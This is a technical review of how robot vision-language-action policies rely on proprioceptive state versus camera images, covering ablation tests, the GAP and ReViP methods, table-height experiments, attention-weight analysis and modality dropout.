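In those trials the state was correct. If it had also been false, the policy would have had neither a view of the scene nor a reliable reading of its arm's position. None of these experiments combines a false pose with a failed camera, so the results with working cameras probably overstate how safe OpenVLA-OFT is. Adding a false pose to a camera failure makes no difference for NORA, because its network never receives the pose. X-VLA needs a roughly correct pose even when it can see the arm.

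## How policies come to rely on the robot's own state instead of the cameras

Most of the LIBERO policies that Cui and colleagues tested hardly reacted to a false hand pose while their cameras worked. Other experiments have found policies that follow the robot's state even when the images plainly contradict it. The training data probably explains much of this difference. If every demonstration starts from the same pose, with the objects in nearly the same places, the state alone predicts the demonstrator's next action well.

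### Why state predicts the demonstrator's next action

Zhao, Chen and colleagues point out that state is the only input in the same continuous physical space as the actions. A network can compute the next hand position from the current one with very little processing. State is also compact. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the hand with seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper opening. When the gripper closes, the last number drops from 1 toward 0, while only a few pixels change in the camera image.

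The robot's state contains clues about where an object is, although joint sensors don't measure objects. A demonstrator sees the cup and steers toward it, so a second into the recording, the hand's position indicates roughly where the cup is. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, calculated how much a trained policy should rely on this clue. The calculation is possible because the policies in this study received the object's position as numbers with random error added, not as images.

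Take one coordinate of the object's position. The state implies a value m, which Malili calls the anchor, with error variance V. The sensor gives a reading Y with error variance s². The policy can combine them by moving a fraction α of the way from the anchor to the reading:

$$\hat{W}=m+\alpha\,(Y-m)$$

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is

$$(1-\alpha)^2V+\alpha^2s^2$$

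Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

Suppose the anchor is typically off by 1 cm and the reading by 2 cm. Then α = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so if the reading puts the object 5 cm to the left of the anchor, the policy's estimate moves only 1 cm left. This is right on the demonstrations, because the combined estimate is typically off by 0.9 cm, less than either source alone.

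The trained policies behaved much like this. On a task of fitting a nut over a peg, policies trained with 12 mm of noise responded to the reading only 23% as strongly as policies trained without noise, which corresponds to an anchor error of about 6.5 mm. A linear model of the same demonstrations put the anchor error near 30 mm and predicted a response of 86%, so V has to be measured on a trained policy rather than estimated from the data alone. Once Malili had measured V at one noise level, the formula predicted the response at other levels with an average error of 0.025, in ten comparisons across two tasks and two kinds of network.

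Policies trained on fewer demonstrations gave the state more weight. A plain feed-forward network gave the camera reading a weight of 0.36 after 50 demonstrations, compared with 0.60 after 200. With little data, the network can overfit to the link between hand and object in the training set, which holds less well for new placements.

### Why the discount fails when the policy drives

A low weight on a sensor reading limits the effect of an error only when the state comes from a demonstrator who could see the object. In that case, with α = 0.2, a reading that is wrong by 1 cm should shift the policy's aim by only 2 mm. At run time, the shift can be larger because the state comes from the policy's own earlier movements, which already followed the bad reading.

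Suppose the reading of an object's position is always 1 cm too far left. Until the gripper touches something, the policy receives the same inputs it would receive from a perfect sensor if the object really were 1 cm further left. It can't respond differently to identical inputs, so if it would reach correctly for the moved object, it must also reach for the false position.

A simplified calculation shows how the error builds up. Assume that the anchor at each query equals the policy's previous estimate, and that the first anchor is correct. With a constant reading error δ, the estimate is wrong after k queries by

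$$e_k=\delta\left[1-(1-\alpha)^k\right]$$

With δ = 1 cm and α = 0.2, the error grows from 0.2 cm after one query to 0.67 cm after five and 0.89 cm after ten, so the low weight only delays the error.

Malili tested this with constant offsets of 1 cm. Fifteen policies performed well enough, and had a low enough α, to give a clear result. All 15 shifted their aim by more than α predicted. Eight shifted it by at least 80% of the offset, and the other seven by less. Three of those seven were feed-forward networks, which also followed a real movement of the object only 60 to 81% of the way, so their smaller shifts reflect a weak response to movement in general rather than resistance to the offset. Nobody has run that check on the other four.

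On a task of moving a can, training with noise also reduced diffusion policies' success when they were tested with perfect readings. Policies trained without noise succeeded in 100% of episodes, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise succeeded in 88%, 65% and 22%. Policies with lower values of α succeeded less often, but the amount of training noise predicts the losses equally well, so α may not be the cause.

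These simulations had no cameras, and the formula hasn't been tested on policies that use images. But the argument about identical inputs doesn't depend on the type of sensor. It applies to any constant error in an object's apparent position, including one from a knocked camera, as long as the rest of the image gives no sign of the fault.

### How state slows the learning of vision

Lu and colleagues studied how training with state affects the visual part of a network. They compared policies with and without state on eight simulated tasks in which the object's position varied and the gripper always started in the same place. The camera-only policies succeeded in 72.6% of trials on average, and the policies with state in 62.8%.

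To find where the loss arose, they ran the camera-only policy in an assembly task but replaced its actions for ten steps with those the policy with state computed from the same observations. The switch had little effect while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it noticeably reduced success when the motion was about to change, for example when the arm had to locate the base for the part it was holding. This doesn't by itself prove that the policy with state made too little use of its images, because any weaker policy would do the most damage at the hardest moments.

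Lu and colleagues tested the visual features more directly. They froze the image-processing part of a policy that also received the robot's state, then trained a new output network on its visual features alone. The new network succeeded in 61% of assembly trials, while a policy trained only on images from the start reached about 83%. Freezing the features put the new network at some disadvantage, but the 22-point gap suggests that the policy with state had learned less from the images.

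Lu and colleagues trace this to the training error. Their network processes images and state separately and then combines the results:

$$\hat{a}=\left(\psi_v(f_v)+\psi_s(f_s)\right)W+b$$

Here f_v and f_s are the visual and state features, and ψ_v, ψ_s, W and b belong to the output network. The correction to the image encoder at each training step is proportional to the remaining error, â − a. State reduces that error quickly, which leaves a weaker training signal for the image encoder. Lu and colleagues argue that this hurts performance at run time because state contains no information about the object. Malili's results indicate that state does contain some information about the object in demonstrations, which would help explain how it can reduce the training error even while the hand is approaching a target.

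Their remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), slows the learning from state. An algorithm first divides each demonstration wherever the hand changes direction, rotation or gripper movement. A small network then estimates the probability ρ that a given step belongs to such a change. The update to the state encoder's weights ω_s becomes

$$\omega_s\leftarrow\omega_s-\lambda(1-\rho)\,\eta\,\nabla_{\omega_s}\mathcal{L}$$

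where η is the learning rate, 𝓛 the training error and λ is 0.3. During steady motion, with ρ = 0, the state encoder takes 30% of its normal step. At ρ = 0.9 it takes 3%. The image encoder always takes its full step. GAP applies for the first 50 of 100 passes through the data, after which state trains normally.

| Task | Cameras only (%) | Cameras and state (%) | Cameras and state, with GAP (%) |
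|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 82.6 | 74.6 | 94.2 |
| Picking from a bin | 63.2 | 48.8 | 70.4 |
| Pushing an object behind a wall | 63.2 | 54.4 | 73.6 |
| Stacking cubes | 65.8 | 54.6 | 77.6 |
| Threading a pin through a hole | 43.6 | 33.2 | 53.0 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 72.6 | 62.8 | 80.7 |

On real arms, policies succeeded in 76 of 120 trials with cameras only, 52 with state and 99 with GAP. GAP also raised the average success of Octo, an older VLA, from 73% to 90% on four simulated tasks, compared with 83% for Octo without state.

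The visual features improved only partly. With GAP, the test on frozen features gave 74% on assembly, still below the camera-only policy. It's also unclear how much the phases matter. The published algorithm averages ρ over each batch of 128 samples, and in random batches that average would barely change from batch to batch, so GAP may work largely by slowing the state encoder's learning throughout training. But assembly success was only 83% when people marked the phases by hand, which a general slowdown wouldn't easily explain. Lu and colleagues write that a small λ weakens the adjustment, but in their formula it strengthens it. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 worked well, while 0.1 and 0.8 did not.

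### Carrying on after a failed grasp

A policy that tracks progress by the robot's own movements may carry on after the task has gone wrong. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the result false completion, in which the policy's actions settle as if the task were finished, although the images show that it isn't.

Li and colleagues provoked the problem in π0 on a real arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They made the gripper close too early, beside the cup, so the gripper reading was consistent with a grasp while the images showed the cup outside the gripper. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm continued to the destination without the cup. When they set the state input to zero, the arm continued without the cup in only 17 of 50 trials and went back for it in the other 33. But zeroing the state also cut success in ordinary trials from 70% to 40%.

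The fall from 46 to 17 is good evidence that the state drove most of these errors. The images also showed closed fingers, which may account for some of the remaining 17. The drop to 40% is harder to interpret because zeros are still a state reading, though an unusual one. Unless the policy had trained with them, part of the drop could come from unfamiliar input and not from missing information. The same change on LIBERO lowered π0's success only from 94.2% to 90.5%.

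Li and colleagues also built a simulated benchmark of eight LIBERO tasks. In five, the simulator forces the gripper open after a grasp, so the object falls. In two, the target and a similar object swap places. In the last, the target and its destination both move. π0 succeeded in 36% of episodes.

This score is weaker evidence of reliance on state than the cup experiment. A forced drop also changes the finger readings, so a policy that relied heavily on its state could in principle detect it. The original OpenVLA, whose only sensor input is one camera image, succeeded only 10% of the time. Removing the state is clearly not enough to make a policy pick up what it has dropped, and smooth demonstrations contain few examples of this.

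ReViP, the remedy in the paper's title, keeps the state and strengthens the visual signal. Once per action chunk, a separate vision-language model examines the scene image and produces a short description, such as that the robot isn't holding the cream cheese. The system compresses this into a vector and uses it to adjust the image and word tokens:

$$\tilde{P}=P+\alpha(\gamma\odot P+\beta)$$

P is the original tokens, γ and β come from the description, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The learned number α sets the strength of the adjustment and is unrelated to Malili's weight.

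ReViP raised success on the benchmark from 36% to 59%, or 62% with a much larger vision-language model. On a real arm, it recovered from a dropped object in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for π0. These gains show that adding a second model to interpret the scene helps, but not that π0 failed because it relied on the robot's state. The extra model might also help a policy that had never learned to recover.

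### A table at a different height

The clearest evidence that state alone can make a policy fail comes from changing the table height. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder, using demonstrations at a table height of 80 cm, and then tested it at 72 and 90 cm, with 30 trials at each height.

| State and wrist cameras | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
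|---|---|---|---|
| State, one ordinary camera | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| State corrected by hand for the table height, one ordinary camera | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| State trained with up to 5 cm of height noise, one ordinary camera | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| No state, one ordinary camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No state, two wide-angle cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the second row, the experimenters shifted the reported height to match the change in the table's height and left the camera view as it was. The policy went from failing every trial to succeeding in every trial. The images had been good enough, and the unfamiliar height reading had caused the failures.

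Yet π0 lost only four points on LIBERO when its reported position was typically 8 cm wrong. Two differences from the pen task could explain this, but no experiment has tested them separately. The LIBERO error changed at random with every reading, whereas a table at the wrong height is off in the same direction throughout. The LIBERO training data was also more varied than the pen task's, for which Zhao, Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the table height and the holder's position fixed, which made the state as predictive as possible.

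Across their real-robot tasks, removing the state raised average success from 0 to 85% at new heights and from 6 to 64% when objects moved sideways. In familiar positions, policies with and without state did about equally well. The improvement occurred only when policies output changes in hand pose. With absolute hand poses, absolute joint angles or changes in joint angle, state-free policies succeeded every time in familiar positions but never in new ones. Changes in joint angle fail because the hand's movement also depends on the arm's current posture. On a higher table, the view from the hand can be the same while the elbow is more bent, so the same joint change moves the hand differently.

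A policy without state also needs to see enough of the task. Zhao, Lu and colleagues mounted two wide-angle cameras above and below the gripper, each covering about 120 by 120 degrees. On the pen task, a policy using an overhead camera and one ordinary wrist camera succeeded 87% of the time at new heights and 27% with the holder moved sideways. Replacing the wrist camera with the two wide-angle cameras raised these rates to 98% and 58%. Removing the overhead camera as well raised both to 100%, probably because moving the holder changes the overhead picture but not the close-up view as the gripper reaches it.

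Removing the state input sometimes helped even without wide-angle cameras. With ordinary wrist cameras, it raised success from 18% to 83% when a shirt-folding robot's arms were in new positions, and from 12% to 78% when a robot fetched a bottle from a refrigerator that had been moved.

### A starting pose that affects which hand moves

State can also influence a choice at the start of a task. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) trained versions of GR00T N1.5 to pick up an apple with either hand of a simulated humanoid. In their early data, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left and in another when it was on the right. A policy could therefore learn to choose a hand from the starting pose without finding the apple, and preliminary tests suggested that it did.

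They replaced this data with about the same number of demonstrations from eight poses, each paired with apples on both sides. Average success over six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy without wrist cameras, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one with them.

The policy with wrist cameras still depended somewhat on the starting pose. From one pose outside the eight, it reached across with its right hand for an apple on the left in 7 of 8 test episodes. When Jung and Park changed the angles of two right-arm joints to match a similar pose without this problem, it used the right hand in 0 of 4. Giving the similar pose the two angles from the problem pose raised right-hand use from 0 of 12 episodes to 7 of 7. Swapping the angles of two other joints had no such effect in either direction.

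The samples are small, but the results are too lopsided to be explained by chance. But they don't show that the joint readings caused the choice, because changing an arm's pose also changes the camera images. Blacking out the right wrist camera cut right-hand attempts for apples on the left from 97% to 41%, so part of the preference depended on vision. In the pen experiment, by contrast, the experimenters corrected the reported height without changing the image.

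### The case for keeping state

Researchers still disagree about whether adding proprioception to a vision-based policy helps. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) describes the literature as unclear on this. Lu and colleagues cite one earlier system that improved with proprioception and another that got worse.

GAP provides the best argument for keeping the robot's state as an input. Policies trained with GAP beat the camera-only policies on all eight simulated tasks, even though they received the same state readings as the policies that did worse than cameras alone. The readings were evidently useful, and the ordinary way of training with them did the harm. How the network combines its inputs also matters. When Lu and colleagues added the visual and state features together instead of concatenating them, success on assembly without GAP rose from 76% to 95%, compared with 82% for cameras alone.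 The same change made stacking worse, so it isn't a general solution.

State also stays the same when the lighting or the colour of an object changes. On assembly, the ordinary policy with state was 16 points behind the camera-only policy when objects were in new places, but 1 point ahead when the lighting or the object's colour changed. A state-free policy lacks this steady input. Zhao, Lu and colleagues warn that their state-free policy may need more training after the background changes, and that an idle second arm sometimes moves unexpectedly.

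Li and colleagues conclude from the drop to 40% that removing state is a poor solution. That holds for a policy that already depends on state, but training without state from the beginning may still work. Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained π0 this way on LIBERO and it scored 94.5%, compared with 93.8% with state. Those were ordinary episodes with working cameras, though. When a camera image went black, state helped both models that Suh and colleagues tested.

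A less drastic option is to give the policy the hand's position relative to where it started the episode, instead of its position in the room. If the hand always starts at the same height above the table, raising the table doesn't change these readings. The correction that worked in the pen task had a similar effect. Jung and Park cite *When Absolute State Fails* as evidence that relative readings can make policies more robust. The policy would still receive the finger positions and the arm's movement since the start, which it could use if a camera failed.

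## What ablations, attention weights and benchmark scores reveal about reliance

On one group of LIBERO tasks, a small policy's success rate was 81 points lower without the robot's state than with it. On a set of kitchen tasks, a larger policy's success rate was one to three points lower without the state. The two results come from different robots and tasks, and also from different tests of reliance, which is how much a policy's behaviour changes when the information in one input changes or disappears. Researchers test reliance in at least five ways.

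| Test | What it measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second policy without the input | Whether the other inputs are enough for a policy that had to learn from them | The second policy may do the task in a different way |
| Remove the input from a finished policy | How much this policy depends on receiving it | The replacement, such as zeros or a black image, is itself unfamiliar |
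| Substitute a plausible wrong value | Whether the policy follows the input's content | The other inputs may contradict the false value |
| Read attention weights or other internal values | Where the input changes the computation | The change may not improve the action, or even reach it |
| Compare predicted with recorded actions | Accuracy along the demonstrator's path | The policy never has to correct its own errors |

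### Removing an input without warning

Researchers use the word ablation both for training without an input and for removing it from a finished policy. Suppose a policy succeeds at rate S_full with every input and S_removed when someone takes one input away at test time. A new policy trained without that input succeeds at rate S_retrained. The loss from removal then has two parts:

$$S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{removed}}=(S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{retrained}})+(S_{\text{retrained}}-S_{\text{removed}})$$

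The first bracket is the loss that remains after a policy has had the chance to learn from the other inputs. The second is the additional loss when the policy has not been prepared for the missing input.

Setting π0's state input to zero lowered its LIBERO score by about four points in Li and colleagues' test, but training it without state did not lower the score in the experiment by Zhao, Lu and colleagues. The whole loss therefore seems to come from giving the policy an input unlike those it was trained on, though the comparison is rough because the training runs were different.

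The second bracket still mixes the policy's need for the input with its reaction to an unfamiliar replacement, as in the tests with black images. If the software passes raw coordinates to the policy, a hand position of zero means the hand is inside the robot's base. If it first subtracts the training average from each reading, as many systems do, zeros describe an average pose, with the gripper perhaps half open.

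Replacing a reading with a plausible wrong value, such as joint readings from another episode, keeps the input mostly familiar to the network, since each reading could have appeared in training. But this tests whether the policy follows the input, not whether it needs it. On one suite, PredVLA's success rate fell far more with false joint and gripper readings than with missing ones. If a substitution has no effect, the input may never have reached the network, as with NORA.

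### Accurate on recordings, unsuccessful in control

The 81-point loss comes from *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper is mainly about speed and presents evidence that VLAs can often produce an action chunk in one refinement step instead of ten. To study why, Chen and colleagues removed inputs one at a time from a small policy with 109 million active parameters, which predicts ten actions per query and executes all of them. The table gives success rates in percent, over 500 episodes per suite.

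| Input removed | Spatial suite | Object suite | Goal suite | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| Image | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
| Wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| Instruction | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| State | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |

Removing the state did the most harm on every suite except the goal suite, where removing the instruction was worse. The exact percentages are less reliable than this ranking, because an earlier version of the paper reported different figures. It gave 62.8% success on the spatial suite and 82.4% on the object suite without the image, and described success without the state as near zero on every suite.

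Chen and colleagues don't say whether they trained the no-state policy separately or removed the state input from a finished policy. They describe the experiment as removing components of a single policy, which suggests removal at test time. But they explain the result by what is easy for a network to learn, which makes more sense if the policy was trained without state. The difference matters because a finished policy could fail only because whatever replaces the state input is unfamiliar to it.

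On recorded demonstrations, the no-state policy predicted the hand's movement about as accurately as the full policy, with 0.93 to 1.03 times the error at each step. An open-loop test would therefore not have revealed that the no-state policy fails four times in five on the object suite.

A second measure missed the failure too. The policy turns random starting numbers **z** and its inputs c into an action chunk φ(**z**; c). Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in the starting numbers could change the chunk:

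$$\sigma_1=\max_{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert=1}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\phi(\mathbf{z};c)}{\partial\mathbf{z}}\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert$$

When σ₁ is below 1, small differences in the starting numbers shrink as the policy computes an action, so the inputs largely determine the action. Removing the image or the wrist camera raised σ₁ above 1 in more cases, while removing the state left it almost unchanged or slightly lower. The no-state policy's actions were about as consistent as the full policy's, but they didn't complete the task.

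Open-loop accuracy can coexist with failure because the test never requires the policy to return to the demonstrator's path after its own errors. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Let x_t be the hand's distance from the path along one axis, ε_t a new random error at each step, and k the fraction of the existing deviation that the policy corrects:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-k)\,x_t+\varepsilon_t$$

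The open-loop test measures only ε_t, the error added at each step, so two policies with the same ε_t would score the same even if only one corrects its deviation. If ε_t is typically 1 mm and the policy corrects a fifth of the deviation per step, the hand's typical deviation levels off at 1.7 mm. With no correction, it reaches about 10 mm after 100 steps, enough to spoil many grasps.

### Restarting from the same moment

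Chen and colleagues tested recovery directly on the object suite. They saved exact simulator snapshots from successful runs of the full policy and failed runs of the no-state policy, 18 of each kind, taken shortly before or at the grasp. Each policy then continued twice from every snapshot, with different starting noise.

| Source of the snapshot | Moment | Full policy succeeded | No-state policy succeeded |
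|---|---|---|---|
| Successful full-policy run | Before the grasp | 36 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Successful full-policy run | At the grasp | 36 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Failed no-state run | Before the grasp | 34 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Failed no-state run | At the grasp | 33 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

The full policy recovered more than 90% of the failed runs, so most of them could still be saved. The no-state policy recovered only 5.6%, partly because the snapshots came only from runs in which it had already failed. The perfect scores in the first two rows are high partly because of a similar selection effect.

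The results are more informative when each policy starts from the other's snapshots. The no-state policy still failed at least half the time when it started from a position from which the full policy had gone on to succeed. Drift accumulated before the snapshot can't fully explain these failures, because the runs began from a good position with the grasp about to begin or already under way.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the state input itself causes the difference in success, but this follows only if the two policies share the same weights. If they were trained separately, they may differ in other ways, including how well they learned to use images. If they do share weights, the unfamiliar replacement for the state could still be the cause. The restart test shows that the full policy could recover where the other could not, but not whether the missing information was responsible.

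Their tentative explanation is that state helps more because it is an explicit signal the network can easily learn from than because it adds information. In LIBERO's fixed scenes, the images already show most of the arm's state. A network may infer that state well enough near the demonstrations but badly a few centimetres away, while a direct reading of the hand's position works in both places.

### When every policy gets its own training

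Zhao and colleagues avoided giving policies unfamiliar replacement inputs by training each policy separately from the same pretrained π0.5. They compared a version without state with five ways of supplying the current state, using 45 single-skill tasks from RoboCasa365 and 50 test episodes per task. They trained separate policies for three families of tasks: moving objects, operating doors and drawers, and using knobs, switches and appliances.

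| How the policy receives state | Moving objects (%) | Doors and drawers (%) | Knobs and switches (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state | 61.7 | 62.7 | 39.5 | 54.6 |
| Text in the prompt | 68.7 | 64.3 | 40.3 | 57.7 |
| Vector beside the image and word tokens | 63.2 | 68.8 | 38.3 | 56.8 |
| Vector in the action module | 61.7 | 65.9 | 39.6 | 55.7 |
| Separate state network | 61.6 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 57.6 |
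| Adjustment of the action module's features | 64.3 | 68.2 | 40.3 | 57.6 |

All five averages are higher with state, but only the text version's gain has a 95% interval that excludes zero (0.2 to 6.1 points). That interval accounts for variation among tasks and episodes but not among training runs, and most of the comparisons use one run per system. The text version may also have an advantage because π0.5 was originally designed to take state as text.

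The effects within some task families were larger than the small average. Supplying the state as text raised success at moving objects by 7.0 points but hardly affected success with knobs and switches. Supplying it as a vector beside the image tokens helped most with doors and drawers, where it added 6.1 points. These gains can't be attributed to information about the arm's posture alone, because the 16 state numbers also include the mobile base's position and orientation in the room.

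Testing a policy with only the current reading also underestimates how much the robot's state can help. Zhao and colleagues trained further policies on 20 longer tasks that each chain two or three skills. Success was 28.4% without state and 28.2% with the current state as a vector in the action module, but it rose to 39.0% when the last eight readings were used there instead.

To test whether the seven extra vectors helped only by giving the network more capacity, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on eight copies of the current reading as a control. It succeeded 30.8% of the time, so most of the gain came from the change between readings, which shows how the arm has been moving. On the single-skill tasks, lengthening the history eventually lowered success, most sharply for knobs and switches.

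They also used a plausible substitution to find when the eight-reading policy depended on this history. In a task of placing two items and then closing a cabinet, they replaced the real history with eight copies of the current reading, as if the arm had been still, and computed the resulting action without executing it. The action changed by 0.20 on average in the middle of a stage and 1.03 at the boundary between stages, a difference that an average over whole episodes would not show. The policy with history closed the cabinet in 56% of 50 matched episodes, compared with 30% for the policy with one reading, although the two had placed both items about equally often.

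### What attention weights can and can't show

Attention weights seem to offer a way to measure reliance without changing any input. In each layer of a transformer, every token takes a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens:

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

The attention weight α_ij from token i to token j is only one factor in token j's effect, which also depends on the value vector **v**_j and on what later layers do with the result. If OpenVLA-OFT spread its attention evenly over its image and state tokens, the single state token would receive about 0.2% of it but could still determine the next action.

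Attention also mixes information between tokens. After the first layer, an image token can contain information about the robot's state, so later attention to that token isn't purely attention to vision. Zhao and colleagues measured this mixing by running trained policies on 180 recorded moments, once with the true state and once with the state vector set to zero. In the version that places one state vector beside the image and word tokens, replacing the zeros with the true state moved 17.3% of the words' attention over the image to different patches and changed the image tokens themselves by 19.6%, both averaged over the last six layers of the vision-language component.

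With eight readings in that position, the shift in attention rose to 22.0%, but success on the long tasks was 33.8%, compared with 34.4% for one reading. The best policy on those tasks, with eight readings in the action module, showed no shift on this measure because its state enters after the vision-language component has run. Someone who looked only at attention in that component would conclude that this policy doesn't use its state, although state history had added about ten points to its success.

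Zhao and colleagues also measured whether state moved the action toward the demonstrator's. Call the action with the state vector set to zero **a**_off, the action with the true state **a**_true and the demonstrator's action **a***. The change due to state and the original error are

$$\mathbf{c}=\mathbf{a}_{\text{true}}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{off}},\qquad \mathbf{r}=\mathbf{a}^*-\mathbf{a}_{\text{off}}$$

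If m is the length of **c** divided by the length of **r**, and θ is the angle between them, the fraction of the error that remains is

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{c}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}=\sqrt{1-2m\cos\theta+m^2}$$

For one reading in the action module, the averages were m = 0.174 and cos θ = 0.079. With these values, the formula gives a remaining error of about 100%, so state changed the action noticeably without bringing it closer to the demonstrator's. About 97% of the error remains with either one reading beside the image tokens (m = 0.297, cos θ = 0.245) or eight readings in the action module (m = 0.382, cos θ = 0.270). These figures are rough because they were calculated from averages rather than from individual cases and then averaged, but they show why a large change inside a network isn't evidence that the change is useful.

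The measurements also compare the true state with a zero vector, which the policy would rarely if ever have received in training. Some of the shifts in attention may therefore come from the unfamiliar zeros rather than the loss of state information. Comparing the true state with a plausible false one would be a cleaner test.

### How both results can hold

The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' no-state policy on recordings is compatible with either training it separately or removing the state from a finished policy. Removing the state does not necessarily make a finished policy much less accurate on recordings. When Zhao and colleagues did this, open-loop error rose by only about 3% at most on the calculation above.

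If Chen and colleagues removed the state from an already trained policy, the two studies don't conflict, because a policy can depend heavily on an input even when another policy trained without it would perform almost as well. The 81-point loss would then come mostly from the second bracket in the first formula, while the kitchen experiment measures only the first bracket.

If training was separate, the conflict is real, and model size might explain it. The small policy has four layers in its image encoder and four in its language component. π0.5 is much larger and had already learned from robot data before Zhao and colleagues trained it further. A small network may need state as an easy signal, while a larger one can learn to judge the hand's position from images. Chen and colleagues also trained a policy with 888 million active parameters, but report the removal experiments only for the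 small one.

LIBERO doesn't require state, since the π0.5 and GR00T policies that Suh and colleagues trained without it did about as well in ordinary episodes as those trained with it. The simpler explanation for the small policy's collapse is therefore that state was removed after training, though the evidence doesn't rule out that a separate policy was trained without it.

### What fixed scenes hide

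The table of removed inputs also shows that, on the object suite, the small policy succeeded 96.0% of the time without the image and 97.2% without the instruction. According to Chen and colleagues, the layouts on this suite stay fixed and only the target object changes, so state and knowledge of the task are enough to solve it. The instruction identifies the task when the image is missing, and the image probably does so when the instruction is missing. Removing one at a time therefore reveals little about how much the policy relies on either, and the paper doesn't report a test with both removed.

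Results on the goal suite support this explanation. Its ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. Without the instruction, success fell to 8.8%, about what a policy would score by always doing the same task. The change in scenes took the same policy from almost no reliance on the instruction to almost complete reliance.

It isn't clear how much vision the policy had without "the image". Chen and colleagues list the wrist camera as a separate removal, so the phrase may refer to the scene image alone. If it means both cameras, 96% is surprising, because policies did so badly when Fei and colleagues made every image black. It would still be possible on this suite, where PredVLA usually succeeded without any sensor feedback.

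Chen and colleagues' larger policy relied on memorised layouts, as its results on LIBERO-Pro show. This benchmark alters LIBERO's tasks in several ways. When objects swapped places, average success was 2.6%, and success on the long tasks fell to zero from 95.6% in the ordinary test. Rewording the instructions did much less harm, with average success at 82.6%. All the cameras worked in these tests, so the policy could in principle have seen where the objects were. Its high score on ordinary LIBERO was therefore no evidence that it used its images to find them.

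Ordinary scores also depend on how often the policy takes in new observations. With the same weights and inputs, the small policy succeeded on the long tasks 85.2% of the time when it executed all ten actions before its next query, and 33.0% when it executed one. If an ablation also changes this interval, researchers could easily mistake the interval's effect for reliance on an input.

Success rates near zero also hide reliance. When Suh and colleagues blacked out GR00T's wrist camera from the start, it succeeded in 8.0% of episodes with state and none without it. The success rates differed by only 8 points, but the arm came close to a joint limit in 20.7% of episodes with state and 75.3% without. On the real WidowX arm, π0.5 failed every trial with the wrist camera blacked out, whether or not it had state. Its closest approach to a joint limit was typically 0.167 radians (nearly 10 degrees)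 with state and 0.007 radians (less than half a degree) without.

These effects aren't always improvements. With a frozen wrist image, π0.5 touched objects other than the target in 19.5% of steps with state input and 12.6% without it, while success was near zero in both cases. State influenced movement in all these tests, even where success rates were almost identical.

### A protocol that would separate the explanations

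No published experiment combines the tests in a way that would settle why a policy fails without its state. One that did could use the same network and data throughout:

1. Train several policies with state and several without it, so that differences between training runs are visible.
2. Give the finished policies with state three replacements: zeros, the average training reading, and readings from another episode at the same stage of the task.
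3. Score every condition on recordings and in closed loop, with the same number of actions per query, and record contact and joint movement as well as success.
4. Save snapshots from successful and failed runs alike, then let every policy continue from every snapshot.
5. Vary the object positions and the arm's starting pose independently, and remove inputs in pairs as well as singly.

The possible explanations predict different patterns of closed-loop success:

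| Explanation | Zeros | Readings from another episode | Trained without state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy reacts badly to an unfamiliar replacement | Low | High | High |
| The policy learned to follow its state | Low | Low | High |
| The other inputs lack necessary information | Low | Low | Low |

Chen and colleagues' preferred explanation, that state is easier to learn from, predicts the same pattern as the last row. Extra demonstrations that start with the hand a few centimetres off its usual path could distinguish the two explanations, because a policy without state could learn from the images how to return. A large gain would mean that the images had contained enough information but the original training had not taught the policy to use it.

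## Training with inputs randomly removed

A policy can fail without an input because the remaining inputs lack necessary information, or because the policy never trained without that input. Modality dropout addresses the second cause by removing whole input streams at random during training. This works well when the test removes a stream in the same way as training did. It is less clear whether the policy also comes to rely less on that stream, and the evidence differs between cameras.

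### One training step

Each step starts from a recorded moment: the images, the state, the instruction and the actions that the demonstrator took next. The training software draws an availability mask, which has a 1 for each stream to keep and a 0 for each stream to remove. It blanks the removed streams and then trains the policy as usual. The target actions stay the same whichever streams are missing. For missing cameras, Jiang and colleagues minimise

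$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{C}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t,m,s_t,\ell),\,a^*\right)\right]$$

where m is the mask, 𝒞 the chosen mix of masks, õ_t the remaining images, s_t the state, ℓ the instruction and a* the demonstrator's actions. 𝓛 is the policy's ordinary training error.

Researchers blank a stream in different ways. Suh and colleagues use a black frame, which passes through the image encoder like any other picture, so the network has to learn for itself that black means absent. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, set all the camera's tokens to zero. Jiang and colleagues exclude the tokens from attention:

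$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{m_j\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k m_k\exp(e_{ik})}$$

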